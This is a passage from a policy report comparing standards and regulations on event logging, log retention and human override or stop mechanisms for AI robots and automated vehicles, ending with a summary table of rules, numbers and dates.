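Manufacturers usually show that they meet a European duty by following a harmonised standard, which gives them a legal presumption of conformity. The European edition of the robot standard ISO 10218-1 still links its clauses on stopping to the 2006 directive, and ISO lists that directive's chapter on mobile machinery as "not covered". Until machinery has its own AI standards, the Omnibus lets manufacturers of machinery with high-risk AI use those written for the AI Act. The general standards on AI logging and oversight could therefore become the standards for robots too, although they were not written for machines that move.

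ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* says that ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI logging, covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events. The standard had reached the final draft stage by 5 June 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). Later that month ISO listed it as under publication, a stage that takes up to seven weeks, so it has probably been published since. CEN, the European standards body, gives 14 June 2027 as the planned date for the European edition in *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

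The European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, is less far along. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows that the draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, with publication planned for 30 May 2027. The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, so it would cover the missing alarm in Rose's case.

The draft makes the provider choose a level of traceability by answering questions about possible harm. If the harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm. For a slow injury, such as joint damage from an exoskeleton, that could take years, longer than the Act's six months.

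The draft's definition of traceability requires less than an audit trail. The logs must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system worked like the version on sale and within its intended purpose. A log might therefore pass without identifying the supervisor who approved a swing of the robot's arm, as long as the robot's purpose allows that movement.

A test of Article 14's stop button would fit best in the companion draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute's entry for the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (DIN, 2026), gives 7 October 2026 as the end of the comment period. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard will contain requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector. Because it must also cover systems such as recruitment software, it is unlikely to specify how fast a robot arm must stop.

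IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from 2021, comes closer to providing a score. Winfield chaired the group that wrote it. It grades the transparency of autonomous systems from 0 (no transparency) to 5, with a separate scale for each of five groups, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. An assessor compares the system with a description of each level. For investigators, the levels broadly range from no recorder to records that help explain the system's decisions.

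A buyer could write a minimum level into a contract, which would be more precise than asking for "adequate logs". But the levels grade what a system can record, not the share of events it actually recorded (its event recall), so the mobile manipulator whose recorder lost every event after the emergency stop might earn the same level as one that lost nothing. A buyer would need to specify event recall as well.

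### How a test house could check a car's override record

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant supervision. The driver can override the system by braking harder than it does or by turning the steering wheel with more force than a threshold the manufacturer specifies. The regulation sets no time limit for the car to give up control.

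The regulation does set a time for the reverse case, in which the car asks the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car must stop itself, but it must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre. At 130 kilometres per hour, the highest speed the amended regulation allows, the car covers about 360 metres in that time.

The system may weaken or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision, but the car must record that it did so. An investigator can therefore distinguish a refused override from one that was never attempted, which is impossible with many robot logs.

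Each car needs a recorder that logs a fixed list of events, including switching the system on and off, takeover requests and their reasons, suppressed inputs, emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions. These records are separate from the crash measurements in an ordinary event data recorder, and their main purpose is to establish whether the driver or the system was in control.

Suppose a test house wants to check the record of a steering override. An engineer drives on a closed track with the system on and a satellite-synchronized clock in the car. She turns the wheel past the threshold, notes the time at which the system switches off, and later reads out the recorder. The regulation gives her something definite to look for at each step:

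| What she checks | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Event | An entry shows that the system switched off |
| Reason | The entry gives the steering override as the cause |
| Time | The timestamp is within 1.0 second of the true time |
| Order | If other entries have the same timestamp, their sequence is clear |
| Software | The version in use at that moment is identifiable |
| Power | The data remain retrievable without the car's main power supply |

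If the entry is missing or its timestamp is 1.4 seconds off, the car fails the test, so the engineer doesn't have to judge whether the log is adequate. The ordering condition would also have exposed the duplicate timestamp in the ethical black box draft's example.

The check can't show whether the car released the steering after 0.1 seconds or 0.9, because the timestamp may be a second off. A single successful override shows that the software can record such an event, but not how often it fails to.

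Little in this approach is specific to cars apart from the steering wheel and pedals. A robot standard could list stop commands, takeovers, refusals and restarts in the same way, and allow a much smaller timing error. Such a standard would be harder to write because robots differ more than cars do, and a list that suits a welding arm would omit most of what matters in a care home. The UN's vehicle forum has been preparing a broader regulation for automated driving systems, planned for 2026, that relies more on the manufacturer's own safety case. A regulation of this kind can cover many kinds of vehicle, but it gives a test house fewer fixed conditions to check.

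### California's thirty seconds and two minutes

California's Vehicle Code requires a manufacturer to certify, before it offers an automated vehicle to the public, that a separate mechanism stores the sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before any collision in autonomous mode. The data must be in a read-only format, and the manufacturer must preserve them for three years. An operator must also be able to take control in several ways, including by using the brake, the accelerator or the steering wheel.

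Thirty seconds covers most of the events leading up to a crash, and three years is three times the Machinery Regulation's retention period for decision data. But the requirement covers what the sensors detected, not why the software acted or who had authorized the trip. It also applies only if there is a collision, so a car that keeps driving after a passenger orders it to stop doesn't have to save any data under this rule if it hits nothing.

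Since July 2026, California has also set a time limit for overriding a whole fleet. When emergency officials send a message that closes an area to driverless cars, the manufacturer has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The two minutes start when the manufacturer receives the message and appear to end when it sends the instruction, so the manufacturer might still comply if a car takes another ten minutes to drive away. Neither this limit nor the recorder requirement applies to a robot that isn't a vehicle, such as the dancing humanoid in the Cupertino restaurant.

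| Rule | Property | Number set | Test method | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic logging | None | None in the Act | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products; machinery through the Machinery Regulation |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Ability to interrupt | None | None in the Act | As for Article 12 |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Log retention | Six months | None in the Act | As for Article 12, but the Omnibus does not require Article 26 for machinery |
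| Machinery Regulation | Emergency stop | None | None in the regulation; ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13855 help with measurement | 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | Stop after a lost signal | A time that the manufacturer specifies | None in the regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | Log of interventions and safety-software versions | Five years | None in the regulation | 20 January 2027 |
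| Machinery Regulation | Data on safety decisions | One year | None in the regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | AI logging | None in its stated scope | Information model for events | Under publication in June 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | AI logging | No fixed retention period for irreversible harm | Provider determines the traceability level | Draft; publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | None in its stated scope | Still in draft | Comments until 7 October 2026 |
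| IEEE 7001 | Transparency to investigators | Levels 0 to 5 | Assessor compares the system with each level | 2021, voluntary |
| UN Regulation 157 | Driver override and event record | Timestamps within 1.0 second; no time limit for yielding | Track tests, readout and document checks | In force since January 2021 |
| California Vehicle Code | Sensor data before a collision | 30 seconds, kept for three years | Manufacturer certifies | In force since 2013 |
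| California Vehicle Code | Order to clear an area | Two minutes | None in the rule | July 2026 |
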